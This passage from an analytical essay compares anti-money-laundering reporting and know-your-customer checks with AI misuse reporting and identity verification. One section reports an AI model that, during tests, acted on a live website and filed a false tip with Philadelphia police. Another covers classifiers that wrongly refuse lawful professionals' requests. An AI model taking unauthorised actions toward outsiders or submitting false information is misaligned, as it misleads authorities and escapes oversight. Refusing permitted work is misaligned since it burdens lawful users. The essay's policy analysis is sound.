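Access is also uneven. American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says*, an article on a 2020 audit, reports that more than 85% of federal law enforcement agencies had direct access, compared with 54% of state agencies and 1% of local ones. A town detective investigating the freight company would have to ask someone else to search, and the auditors estimated that few local agencies made such requests.

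### What police do with them

The best survey of users is in GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020). It went to 5,257 investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies, and about 57% replied. An estimated 72% of those who conducted investigations from 2015 to 2018 had used Bank Secrecy Act reports, which include SARs and cash reports. They most often found the reports useful for identifying new suspects or expanding existing cases.

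IRS criminal investigators use the database mainly to look up information and only occasionally to find new cases. In fiscal year 2025, they searched it in 94% of their cases, but only 11.7% of their new investigations originated from a filing. Since 89% of those filings were SARs, about one new case in ten started with a SAR.

Investigators' use of the database doesn't show how many individual reports are useful. FinCEN lists about 20,000 SARs that named people under investigation in five FBI programmes, or 0.4% of the year's total. The share of useful reports is higher, because other agencies use them too and a report can become useful years later.

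*From Suspicion to Action*, a report by the EU's police agency (Europol, 2017), found that authorities in the EU investigated only about 10% of suspicious transaction reports, the European equivalent of SARs, any further, and that this share had hardly changed since 2006. The figure is approximate because countries count both reports and investigations differently. Redhead similarly puts the share of reports of immediate use to the police at less than 10%.

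The results of urgent reports about stolen money are easier to count. Under FinCEN's Rapid Response Program, victims' banks and the police ask for help to stop fraudulent transfers. The programme received reports of $362.6 million in fiscal year 2025, and its partners froze half of that and returned $95.5 million to victims. Such a report includes a victim, an amount and a destination account, whereas a typical SAR describes only a pattern that someone found odd.

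### What the bank hears back

Law enforcement agencies mostly don't record how they use banks' reports, so FinCEN has little feedback to give the banks, according to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022). Congress had ordered the Justice Department to produce yearly figures, including how often reports contributed to arrests and convictions, but none of the agencies the department contacted supplied them. The department has since surveyed its agencies' record systems and added some statistics to its second report.

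The approval rate of more than 90% that FinCEN cites comes from a survey that about 1,400 users answered in fiscal year 2025. But GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found response rates of only 2% to 10% in the surveys from 2018 to 2022. People who find a database useful are probably more likely to answer questions about it. FinCEN warns that low response rates may limit what the latest survey can show.

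Britain has the same problem. Accountants told their professional body that they were frustrated by the lack of feedback and by seeing no action after they reported, according to ICAEW's *Suspicious Activity Reports 2025* (2025). The UK Financial Intelligence Unit can't give feedback on individual suspicious activity reports.

FinCEN gives banks general feedback through alerts, advisories and similar notices. It published 12 of these in fiscal year 2025, on subjects from oil smuggling to sextortion. Banks can learn from them what to look for, but not whether their own reports were useful, so they can't use the outcomes of those reports to retune their rules or train their models.

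### Crying wolf

Without feedback, a bank decides what to report mostly by considering what could happen to it. The economist Előd Takáts (2011) modelled that decision in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*. His argument can be reduced to five steps:

1. A bank monitors a transaction and forms a view of how likely it is to be laundering, but can never be sure.
2. The bank either reports the transaction or doesn't. The report can't convey exactly how suspicious the bank was, and nobody can verify that afterwards.
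3. If the bank stays silent and the government later proves laundering, the bank pays a fine. It pays nothing for a report that turns out to be useless, apart from the cost of writing it.
4. Higher fines therefore lead the bank to report less suspicious transactions.
5. The government can't distinguish the weak reports from the strong ones, so each report becomes a poorer guide to where it should investigate.

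A simplified formula shows where the bank draws the line. Let *p* be the chance that a transaction is laundering, *c* the cost of filing a report, *q* the chance that the government proves laundering the bank didn't report, and *F* the fine. Staying silent costs the bank *p·q·F* on average, so it files when that is more than *c*:

**report if p > c / (q·F)**

Suppose a report costs $200 and the government proves 5% of unreported laundering. The bank has 100 transactions with a 40% chance of being laundering, 1,000 with a 3% chance and 20,000 with a 0.1% chance. The police have time to investigate 100 reports, which they pick at random. (All these numbers are invented.)

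| Fine | Bank reports anything above | Reports | Laundering among them | Cases police find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 4% | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| $1 million | 0.4% | 1,100 | 70 | about 6 |
| $10 million | 0.04% | 21,100 | 90 | fewer than 1 |

Under the largest fine, the bank reports more than twice as much laundering, but the police find almost none. If the bank reported every transaction, the police would learn nothing from its reports.

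Takáts recommends lower fines and a fee for each report. Removing fines altogether would leave banks with no reason to monitor. A fee discourages weak reports while letting the government keep the fine large enough to make banks monitor. In the example, a fee of $1,800 on top of the $200 cost would bring the line back to 4% even with a $1 million fine. The drawback is that a bank short of money would have a reason not to report a real suspicion.

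The formula also has an implication for AI, though not one Takáts draws. If a language model cut the cost of writing a report from $200 to $2, the line would fall a hundredfold, as it would if the fine rose from $100,000 to $10 million. Banks that buy such tools to save money could therefore flood the police with reports even if the law stayed the same.

### Whether the model fits the evidence

AML officers at several banks call such filings "defensive reports" or "cover-my-ass reports", according to *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?* (Jensen, Hansen and Rose, 2025). The Egmont Group (2026), the international association of financial intelligence units, finds that defensive or poor reports, particularly from outside the financial sector, make it harder for a unit to produce actionable intelligence.

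Jensen and colleagues tested whether more reports bring more convictions by comparing the number of reports in 28 EU countries from 2006 to 2014 with money-laundering convictions over the following years. Reporting ranged from fewer than four reports a year per 100,000 people to more than 2,300.

In the initial analysis, countries with more reports had more convictions, but with diminishing returns: the relationship was a power law with an exponent below one. If the exponent were 0.5, for example, doubling the reports would correspond to about 41% more convictions. But both numbers were rising over time. Once the researchers compared each country with itself and allowed for a general trend over the years, they could no longer find a reliable link between reports and convictions.

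This finding is evidence against treating a rising number of reports as success, but it doesn't prove that extra reports are worthless. The study covered so few countries and years that it could easily have missed a modest effect. Convictions for money laundering also leave out reports that helped to solve other crimes, such as fraud or murder. The study didn't measure fines, so it tests whether extra reports help, not why banks file them.

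Other tests, which Jensen and colleagues summarise, come closer to the model. Pellegrina and colleagues (2023) concluded from Italian data that bankers there probably do cry wolf. Unger and van Waarden (2009) found that laundering convictions fell in the United States as reports rose, while the opposite happened in the Netherlands. They attributed this to an adversarial legal tradition in the United States and a cooperative one in the Netherlands. The countries differ in too many ways for this comparison to settle the matter, but the pattern is what Takáts would predict.

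### The case for weak reports

Many investigators would reject step five of the model because they search for a name rather than pick 100 reports at random from a pile. A weak report that nobody would have opened on its own can then be valuable.

If the six students who paid the same freight company use six different banks, each bank might file only a weak report. An investigator who searches for the freight company would find all six reports and see that the students' money was going to the same place.

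The odds formula from the section on false alarms shows how several weak reports on the same customer can together be strong evidence. Suppose one customer in 1,000 is a launderer, and each weak report multiplies the odds by ten. One report raises the chance to 1%, two raise it to 9% and three to 50%. This holds only if the reports are independent, and three banks that use the same vendor's rules may all be making the same mistake.

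Investigators can review hundreds of reports for a single case. Agencies nominated 37 successful prosecutions for FinCEN's law enforcement awards in fiscal year 2025, and investigators had reviewed 16,172 reports in those cases, or about 437 per case. Award nominees are not typical cases, and some of the reports were probably cash reports rather than SARs. But this use of reports explains why police told GAO that raising the reporting thresholds would harm investigations.

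I think both sides are right about different uses of the same report. Additional weak reports do harm when someone has to read each one and decide what to do, but they can help when someone searches the archive for a name. Such a search won't find a launderer whom nobody is looking for, and the archive also holds the names of many innocent people.

### Duties to report AI incidents

AI reporting has no equivalent of the SAR. The closest legal duty is the EU AI Act's requirement to report serious incidents involving the Act's high-risk systems. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

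Under the AI Act, the system's provider must report a serious incident to the national authority once it has established that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. It must do so within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, or within ten days if someone has died and two days if critical infrastructure has been disrupted. A bank or hospital that uses the system and identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then the authority. If equivalent EU reporting rules already bind the provider, as they may for a bank that builds its own system, the Act requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

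EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to delay the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty since August 2025 to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Since January 2026, California has required developers of such models to report certain critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

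None of this would cover a banker who pastes client balances into a chatbot. But older laws that never mention AI can still apply to a bank or hospital, depending on what happened:

| Event | Report goes to | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals use a faked voice to defraud a US bank's customer | FinCEN, as a SAR | 30 days from initial detection |
| A computer-security incident seriously disrupts a US bank | Its federal regulator | 36 hours after the bank determines this |
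| An AI failure causes a major IT incident at an EU financial firm | Its national regulator | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of awareness |
| Staff leak personal data through a chatbot in the EU | Data protection authority, unless risk is unlikely | 72 hours from awareness |
| A US hospital leaks the records of 500 or more patients | Patients and the health department | 60 days from discovery |

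These reports go to different authorities, so nobody can search them together the way an investigator searches SARs. FinCEN has partly solved this for one kind of AI misuse, deepfake fraud. Its November 2024 alert asked banks to put a set phrase in any related SAR, so an investigator can find all of those SARs with one search.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal reported later that month that OpenAI's automated monitoring had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over descriptions of gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed the account, and some wanted to tell the Canadian police. OpenAI banned it but didn't report it, because it judged that the case didn't meet its standard for contacting the police, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

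The monitoring therefore worked up to the point of human review, but the information went no further because OpenAI decided not to report it. Banning a user does not inform the police. It may not even stop the user, since OpenAI later found that the attacker had opened a second account.

In a letter to the Canadian government at the end of February, OpenAI said it had loosened its standard for reports. It no longer requires a user to have revealed a target, a method and a time before it will consider one. It also promised the Canadian police a direct contact and said it would get better at detecting banned users who return. OpenAI said it would have reported the account under the new rules. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April.

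No one knows whether a report would have prevented the attack. But the police had already visited the home several times, including over mental health concerns, and had once removed guns that they later returned. A weak report is most useful in this situation, because the police could have combined it with what they knew. OpenAI had no access to the police file, so it judged the conversations without the facts that might have made them alarming.

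Hindsight makes the decision look easier than it was. Suppose a supplier's reviewers see 10,000 accounts a year with violent content, and ten of the users later attack someone. A strict standard produces 200 reports, which include three of the ten, while a looser one produces 5,000 reports, which include eight. Reporting the five extra attackers therefore takes 4,800 extra reports, or 960 each, and most of those would concern people who were writing fiction or venting. OpenAI has published no figures that would allow a real calculation. Many people would accept the extra reports to stop a mass shooting, but police would then visit thousands of harmless people, some of them in a mental health crisis.

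### A million reports about child abuse images

US law takes a different approach to child sexual abuse material. Online providers have no general duty to search for it, but if they actually know of apparent material, they must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the national clearing house. Providers that knowingly fail to report face large fines.

The clearing house received about 67,000 AI-related reports in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images in data it had collected to train AI models. Many people had instead taken the surge as a measure of how much abuse material criminals were making with AI. Amazon didn't provide details of where the images came from, and the clearing house said the police therefore couldn't act on the reports.

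Amazon explained that it set its scanning to catch too much rather than too little, and that the data lacked the details a useful report needs because it came from third parties. Amazon had told the clearing house this in advance and sent the reports through a separate channel to avoid diluting its other reports.

The incentives closely match the crying-wolf model, because there is a fine for failing to report but no penalty for filing a useless report. The separate channel is a sensible answer to the fifth step, because staff who know which reports are weak can still read the strong ones first. The public statistics were still distorted, because they counted a match in a training set the same as a report that could lead investigators to a child.

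### A false tip from an AI model

In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's AI models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, together with other cases in which Claude had acted on real websites during tests and internal work. The company called the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

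The tip was marked as spam, so it probably wasted little police time. The Philadelphia police called the delay of about two months in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times.

A reporting deadline alone would not have fixed the delay. The 30-day deadline for a SAR and the 15-day deadline under the EU AI Act both start only when someone notices the problem, so neither gives a firm a reason to notice sooner. The false tip would probably not count as a serious incident under the EU's definition, since nobody was hurt. A hospital or broker that runs its own agents should therefore set itself a deadline for reviewing what they send to outsiders, starting when the agent acts rather than when someone discovers what it did.

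The episode also illustrates a larger risk to reporting systems. An AI agent can invent thousands of tips at almost no cost, while a person has to spend time on each one. If police get many invented tips, they will have to filter more strictly and will miss some genuine ones.

### Choosing a reporting standard

A firm writing a policy on when to report AI misuse must decide how sure it needs to be before it reports. OpenAI has dropped one of the standards below, and the others are in use or soon will be. The errors are inferred from the standards' wording and the record above, not measured.

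| Standard | Where it applies | What it tends to miss | What it tends to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | US reports of child abuse material | Anything the firm doesn't look for | Automated matches with few details |
| Reason to suspect | SARs | Activity that monitoring never flagged | Weak reports filed for protection |
| Credible and imminent harm | OpenAI until early 2026 | Vague or slow-building threats | Very little |
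| Credible harm without a known target or time | OpenAI since then | Threats that read like fiction | Fiction and angry talk |
| Likely link to serious harm | EU AI Act | Near misses, and harm that nobody traces to AI | Little, but reports come after the harm |

A "reason to suspect" standard holds a bank responsible for what it should have suspected from the facts it had, even if its reviewers failed to notice. That gives the bank a reason to monitor properly and to report anything doubtful. An "actual knowledge" standard has the opposite effect, because a firm can avoid knowing by not monitoring.

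The "credible and imminent" standard fails in a different way, because a threat has to pass both tests and reviewers who are unsure about either one can decide not to report. If a real threat has an 80% chance of seeming credible and a 40% chance of seeming imminent, and the two are independent, only 32% of real threats would lead to a report. Imminence is especially hard to judge from a chat, since a user has no reason to give the supplier a date.

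Different kinds of misuse need different reporting standards. When someone's life is threatened, a firm should probably drop the imminence test and accept more false reports, provided that an experienced person reads each one before it goes to the police. A bank already has to use the SAR standard for suspected fraud. The police can do little about a leak of client data, but the data protection authority and the clients need to know about it.

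Firms could reduce the conflict between missing cases and filing useless reports by stating how strong each suspicion is. Takáts's result depends on every report looking the same to the police. A report marked "one weak signal, no known victim" can stay in a searchable archive, while one with a named victim and account goes to someone who can act that day. Firms might mark everything as urgent to protect themselves, so the authorities would have to compare the marks with what they later found and tell the firms the result. Banks have rarely received such feedback.

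## Identity checks, information sharing and the exclusion of lawful users

A bank's suspicions are better founded when it knows the customer. The florist's nine cash deposits looked odd for a small flower shop, but they would look low for a supermarket. KYC checks tell the bank who its customers are, but also give it grounds to turn people away. AI suppliers have begun to copy these checks.

### What a bank gains from knowing its customers

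A US bank must collect a new customer's name, address, date of birth and identification number, and check them against documents or other records. For a company, it generally must also identify anyone who owns at least 25% and one person who runs the business. It screens these names against government sanctions lists, asks what the account is for, and gives the customer a risk rating. It asks high-risk customers more questions and reviews them more often.

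The rating matters because it divides customers into groups with different base rates of money laundering. Suppose a bank has 100,000 customers, of whom 200 launder money. KYC sorts them into 90,000 people and firms with a clear source of income, of which 20 launder money, and 10,000 companies whose owners or business are hard to confirm, of which 180 do. The base rate is about 0.02% in the first group and 1.8% in the second. If the bank applies one rule to everyone, with a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2%, fewer than 1% of the alerts in the first group are correct, compared with 42% in the second.

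The bank can then demand stronger evidence before it flags a clear customer and accept weaker evidence for an opaque one. (All the numbers are invented.)

| | One rule for everyone | A separate rule for each group |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and false-positive rates, clear customers | 80% and 2% | 50% and 0.2% |
| Detection and false-positive rates, opaque companies | 80% and 2% | 90% and 4% |
| Launderers flagged | 160 | 172 |
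| Lawful customers flagged | about 2,000 | about 570 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 7% | 23% |

The bank catches more launderers with about a third as many alerts. Changing a single rule could not do that without better data or a better model. But a lawful owner of an opaque company is now 20 times as likely to set off an alert as a lawful customer in the other group.

The gain also depends on launderers staying in the group KYC assigned them to. If more than 30 of the 180 manage to pass as clear customers, the separate rules catch fewer launderers than the single rule did. Banks therefore have to keep checking whether customers still match their profiles.

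### A scheme spread over several banks

Even a bank that knows its own customers well sees only its part of a scheme. Suppose a network has 30 accounts, five at each of six banks, and money passes once between every pair of accounts, making 435 payments. Each bank sees both ends of ten payments, or about 2%, and one end of another 125. For those 125, it knows only the name and account number of the customer at the other end.

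Section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets police ask banks, through FinCEN, whether they have dealt with a named suspect. The responses provide some evidence of how widely suspects spread their banking. According to FinCEN, police asked about 6,883 subjects in fiscal year 2025 and received 64,259 positive responses, or about nine per subject. The average suspect doesn't necessarily have accounts at nine banks, because a response can concern an old transaction and one bank might respond more than once.

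Banks can also ask each other for information. Section 314(b) of the same Act protects registered financial institutions from liability when they share information to identify possible money laundering or terrorist activity, as FinCEN's *Information Sharing Under Section 314(b)* explains. They may share the facts behind a SAR, but generally may not share the report itself or reveal that it exists.

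Use of the scheme is growing from a low base. FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2023* (2024) counted about 26,400 SARs that mentioned section 314(b). The 2025 figure was about 65,480, even though the number of registered firms had fallen from 7,790 to about 7,200. The 2025 reports still made up only 1.4% of all SARs, and fewer than a quarter of registered firms filed any. These counts probably understate how much information is shared, because some banks may not mention the sharing in their reports.

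In June 2026, FinCEN issued guidance to encourage more sharing. According to Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026), the guidance confirms that the protection covers suspected fraud, including attempts, and that a bank doesn't have to identify any criminal proceeds before sharing. Banks may share in real time, by phone or through a shared platform. One benefit listed in Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud* is that banks can warn each other about repeat offenders who move between institutions.

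The scope of the protection is less certain than the guidance implies. Daniel Stipano, a former OCC official, points out in American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* that no court has tested the protection and that the statute covers money laundering rather than fraud. A cautious bank might therefore still not share fraud data.

### Singapore and the Netherlands

Singapore built COSMIC, a central platform that six large banks have used since April 2024 to share information about customers. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime*, the banks may share a customer's information only when the customer's red flags reach a set threshold, and only to address the misuse of companies, the misuse of trade finance or the financing of weapons proliferation. These limits keep most customers' details off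 the platform.

Sun (2026) reported in *S’pore tough on financial crime but some improvements needed* that COSMIC, in its first year, led banks to close more than 1,150 suspicious accounts and helped to detect two suspicious networks. The two networks are the better evidence for information sharing, because a single bank is bad at finding networks. The closures show that banks acted on what they learned, but not how many of the customers were criminals.

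Singapore seems aware of this risk. An official quoted by The Edge Singapore said a bank shouldn't end a relationship solely because of information from COSMIC, even if the customer is on its watchlist. Fintech News Singapore reports that the central bank plans to expand the platform within two years and wants to avoid "undue de-risking", the industry's term for dropping customers to avoid the risk they bring.

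In a more ambitious effort, five Dutch banks (ING, ABN AMRO, Rabobank, Triodos and de Volksbank) set up Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) to search their combined business payments for patterns, replacing customers' names with codes. Pooling data this way would have let the six banks in the example above see all 435 payments. But pooling works by including everyone, and in 2022 the Dutch data protection authority warned that a bill to extend joint monitoring would open the way to mass surveillance by banks.

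European law ended the project. In February 2024 it emerged that joint monitoring conflicted with the EU's new AML regulation (Mondaq, *Joint approach to money laundering by Dutch banks under fire*), and in July the banks announced that they would wind TMNL down (O'Donoghue, 2024, *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*). According to O'Donoghue, the Dutch financial intelligence unit called the decision "premature" and drew attention to employers in sectors such as construction and parcel delivery who pay staff partly in criminal cash.

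The EU regulation will allow partnerships to share information about higher-risk customers when it takes effect in July 2027. *EU-Anti-Money Laundering Framework Alert* (2025), by the consultancy Projective Group, concludes that the new package appears to leave more room for collaboration. The permitted sharing looks more like COSMIC than TMNL. Limiting it to higher-risk customers protects most people's privacy, but a network of accounts that each look ordinary would never qualify.

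### Lawful customers who lose their accounts

If the bank in the first example closed the accounts of all 10,000 opaque companies, it would remove 180 of its 200 launderers. It would also expel 9,820 lawful customers, or about 55 for each launderer removed, and the launderers could apply to another bank.

A bank may close accounts without believing that any particular customer is a criminal. If a money-transfer shop brings in $2,000 a year and costs $5,000 a year to monitor, closing its account makes financial sense whether or not the shop is honest. A possible fine gives the bank another reason to close it.

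GAO surveyed banks along the US border with Mexico and estimated in 2018 that about 80% had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk. About the same share had limited or refused accounts for high-risk customers because those customers drew closer scrutiny from regulators. Some of the closures were surely justified, but the survey couldn't identify which. Internationally, the number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, according to BIS data, but low profits and mergers contributed to the fall as well as AML rules.

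The Dutch central bank (DNB) acknowledged in *Fight against money laundering must be more focused* that there are questions about measures that restrict access for certain high-risk customers or groups of customers. Its later report, *Integrity Supervision in Focus* (2026), finds that the major banks have made the most progress against discrimination, while payment firms are roughly where banks were a year earlier. It warns that policies that appear neutral can discriminate indirectly. For example, if a bank questioned every transfer to one country, this would mostly affect people with family there.

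People who lose their accounts often can't find out why, because a frank explanation might reveal that the bank had filed a suspicious activity report (SAR). US banks are still allowed to discuss the underlying facts, but a vague letter carries less legal risk. Britain requires payment firms to give 90 days' notice and a reason when they end contracts made since late April 2026, with exceptions where they suspect crime. Customers wrongly suspected of crime may therefore benefit least from the rule.

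Keeping a bad customer also harms people. Gibson Dunn reports that EagleBank agreed in June 2026 to pay about $9.7 million because it had knowingly let favoured clients run a cheque fraud. Compliance staff had tried to close the accounts, but the chief executive and the chief credit officer repeatedly overruled them.

### The US dispute over political closures

In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "politicized or unlawful debanking". It told regulators to find banks that restrict services because of a customer's political or religious beliefs or lawful business, penalise them where appropriate and refer certain cases to the Attorney General. In June 2026 the US Attorney's office in Washington reportedly sent subpoenas to several of the largest banks, asking for the names of customers dropped for political reasons and an explanation of each account closure.

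There is stronger evidence that banks close accounts because of a customer's industry than because of a customer's beliefs. The OCC reported in preliminary findings in December 2025 that the nine largest national banks had restricted certain lawful industries, such as firearms and oil and gas, between 2020 and 2023. Reuters searched about 8,400 complaints to the US consumer finance regulator about closed accounts and found only 35 that used words such as "politics", "religion" or "Christian". That suggests closures based on belief are rare, though people who don't know why they lost an account can't give the reason in a complaint.

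Secrecy makes the dispute hard to settle in public. A bank accused of dropping a church for its beliefs may have filed a SAR about the church's treasurer and be unable to say so. Another bank could use the same secrecy to hide a political decision. Prosecutors can get the files, so the subpoenas are a more promising source of evidence than either side's anecdotes.

### KYC for computing power

The best-known proposal to apply KYC to AI was aimed at the companies that rent out computing power. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government should:

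1. set a threshold of total computation, and revise it as training becomes more efficient;
2. require providers to check customers above it, keep records and report those that match high-risk profiles;
3. build the staff and expertise to run the scheme in the Commerce Department;
4. persuade other countries to adopt compatible rules.

Cloud providers already bill by chip-hours, so they could calculate how much computation a customer has used without reading any of its data. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. Egan and Heim point out that a provider can cut off a cloud customer at any time, whereas a government can't recall an exported chip. They expect that providers would have to cooperate to limit evasion, for the same reason that banks do.

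The US government took up part of the idea in October 2023, when an executive order directed the Commerce Department to require cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained very large models, with an initial threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In January 2024, the department proposed a rule that would also have required the companies to verify foreign customers' identities. It had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

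The scheme would have done little for a bank or hospital because it covered the training of powerful models, while the misuse in the earlier examples involves models that already exist.

### A three-tier scheme for biology

In *Know your scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) use AML as a model for controlling AI tools that design proteins and genomes. They argue that software can't reliably identify dangerous designs, so the company hosting the tool should also find out who is using it.

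In the first tier, a university or company confirms a researcher's identity and purpose, vouches for them and accepts responsibility. In the second, software compares each design with known pathogens. If the designs resemble flu proteins, a vaccine researcher would pass a human review, but someone who claimed to be studying mitochondria would face further questions. The third tier adds up weak signals over time and looks for work that doesn't fit the stated purpose. A person must review the case before the host suspends anyone.

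The design is sensible and uses the main strength of KYC, a record of expected activity, but its incentives are worrying. An institution that repeatedly vouches for people who cause trouble could lose access for all its staff, so a university with 2,000 researchers using the tool would have little reason to sponsor an independent scientist, however harmless. Feldman and colleagues would treat a refusal to sponsor someone as a further sign of risk. But the university may have refused only because sponsoring a stranger brings it no benefit, just as a bank may close an account only because the customer is unprofitable.

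They also propose that hosts share lists of the people they have excluded, so that someone banned from one tool can't move to another. Suppose five hosts each wrongly ban one lawful user in 1,000 a year, and their mistakes are unrelated. A researcher who uses all five tools then has about a 0.5% chance each year of being wrongly banned from at least one. If the hosts share a list, a wrongful ban from one tool becomes a ban from all five.

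Feldman and colleagues would limit the lists to objective categories, such as confirmed misrepresentation, which should prevent some mistakes. They would leave appeals to each host. It would be worth adding Singapore's safeguard that no bank should drop a customer based on shared information alone.

Their prediction that lawful researchers would face minimal friction is plausible for staff of large universities, who are used to such approvals, but nobody has yet measured the scheme in use. They acknowledge that the scheme can't control models people download and run themselves, and that it wouldn't fully stop insiders or states that set up front institutions.

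### Verified access and wrongful refusals

AI suppliers have begun to use identity checks. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required organisations to provide a government-issued identity document before they can use some of its advanced models through its API. In February 2026, it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives verified security professionals fuller use of its models for defensive work. In April 2026, Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software.

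Biology seems to be behind on user verification. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of which biological requests a model should refuse, found that nobody had systematically deployed it for AI biosecurity. The paper lists the obstacles as shared credentials, uneven oversight between institutions, false identities, and the difficulty of verifying a user's intent as well as identity. It also warns that refusing harmless questions burdens scientists who rely on AI.

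Average refusal rates don't show how heavily wrong refusals can fall on particular groups of lawful users. Suppose a classifier wrongly refuses 0.05% of all requests, about the rate Anthropic reported for its newer classifier, and every wrong refusal falls on the 2% of requests that come from security and biology professionals. The classifier would then wrongly refuse 2.5% of those professionals' requests, or one every other day on average for someone who sends 20 a day. This is an inference, because the published rate isn't broken down by profession.

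Banning a user does more harm than refusing a request. In 2022 the New York Times reported on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his young son's groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the images as abuse, and the company closed the father's account. The police cleared him, but Google wouldn't restore the account. Nothing in the images showed that a doctor needed them. An AI supplier reading a nurse's or a fraud investigator's prompts may lack the same kind of context.

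Anthropic publishes regular counts of the accounts it bans, the appeals it receives and the appeals it grants. Successful appeals come to well under 1% of bans. That would suggest few bans are mistaken if everyone wrongly banned appealed and Anthropic judged every appeal correctly. But many banned accounts probably belong to spammers who never appeal, and some lawful users will switch to a competitor instead of appealing. To estimate the error rate, a supplier would have to review a random sample of its bans, including those nobody appealed.

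### Sharing between AI suppliers

A person banned by one AI supplier can open an account with another, as a launderer can with a second bank. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Those categories do not include the names of banned customers. Section 314(b) would not protect an AI supplier that shared such names, because it covers only financial institutions. Egan and Heim had asked the government to clarify how antitrust law applies when cloud companies share information.

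The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 goes a little further in its general wording. Its text, as given in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), describes policymakers, researchers and developers as "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". The details are weaker, as the signatories "recognize the value" of better arrangements for sharing news of serious cyber incidents, loss of control over AI and other early signs of serious harm, and will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

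*Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, listed six governments and ten companies as signatories to an AI declaration and noted that others could join. The Dutch government's list has nine of each. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. Neither list includes the United States, Google or Meta. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, reported that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth.

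The complaint is fair, but a binding duty to share names would be premature. COSMIC began with six banks, covered three risks and set a threshold for each disclosure. AI suppliers could start the same way, perhaps by sharing the methods behind a fraud without naming the customer. In any case, the Paris text covers only serious harm, so it probably wouldn't apply to a broker who misused a chatbot to promote a share.

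### Limits on reading what staff type

An employer already knows who its staff are, so it gets the main benefit of know-your-customer (KYC) checks at almost no cost. The law, rather than cost, limits how much more it can do.

In Europe an employer needs a lawful basis for reading staff prompts, must tell staff about the monitoring, and should collect no more than the purpose requires. Consent is usually a poor basis, because an employee can't freely refuse an employer. The leading case is *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). A company had read an engineer's messages on a work account, including intimate ones to his fiancée and brother, and dismissed him for using the account privately. The European Court of Human Rights held that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his privacy. They should have asked whether the company had warned him beforehand, how intrusive the monitoring was, what reason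 the company had for it, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

An employer that applies those questions to prompts would have reason to use software that searches for client account numbers rather than a manager who reads everything, and to show a reviewer only the flagged passage. In Germany, a works council normally has a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff. The EU's AI Act classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour as high-risk, and that category could include some prompt classifiers once the rules take effect.

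US law gives employers more freedom to monitor staff, especially on the employer's own systems and after giving notice. New York requires written notice of electronic monitoring. Federal labour law protects employees who act together over pay and conditions, so a firm that used its misuse monitor to find staff drafting a joint complaint about wages could break the law.

These limits reduce detection somewhat, but they also help the firm, because staff who know what the monitor looks for and who reads the results have less reason to ask their questions on a personal phone instead.

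### When an identity check is worth its cost

Identity checks can be cheap. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* found that checking a customer who orders synthetic DNA cost $14.04 by hand and $1.18 with the best AI model, including human review. The study recommends that a person still decide whether to ship the order. At those prices, checking a million users of an AI system would cost about $14 million by hand or $1.2 million with AI. If only 10,000 of them wanted sensitive functions, checking just those users would cost about $140,000 by hand or $12,000 with AI.

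The larger burden falls on lawful people who fail the check. Suppose ten of the 10,000 users intend serious harm, and the check stops eight of them along with 500 lawful users. It then excludes about 63 lawful users for each dangerous one, a slightly worse ratio than that of the bank that dropped every opaque company. If appeals restore access for 400 of the 500, the ratio falls to about 13. The roughly 9,500 lawful users who passed without an appeal may also gain, because the supplier can now refuse fewer of their requests.

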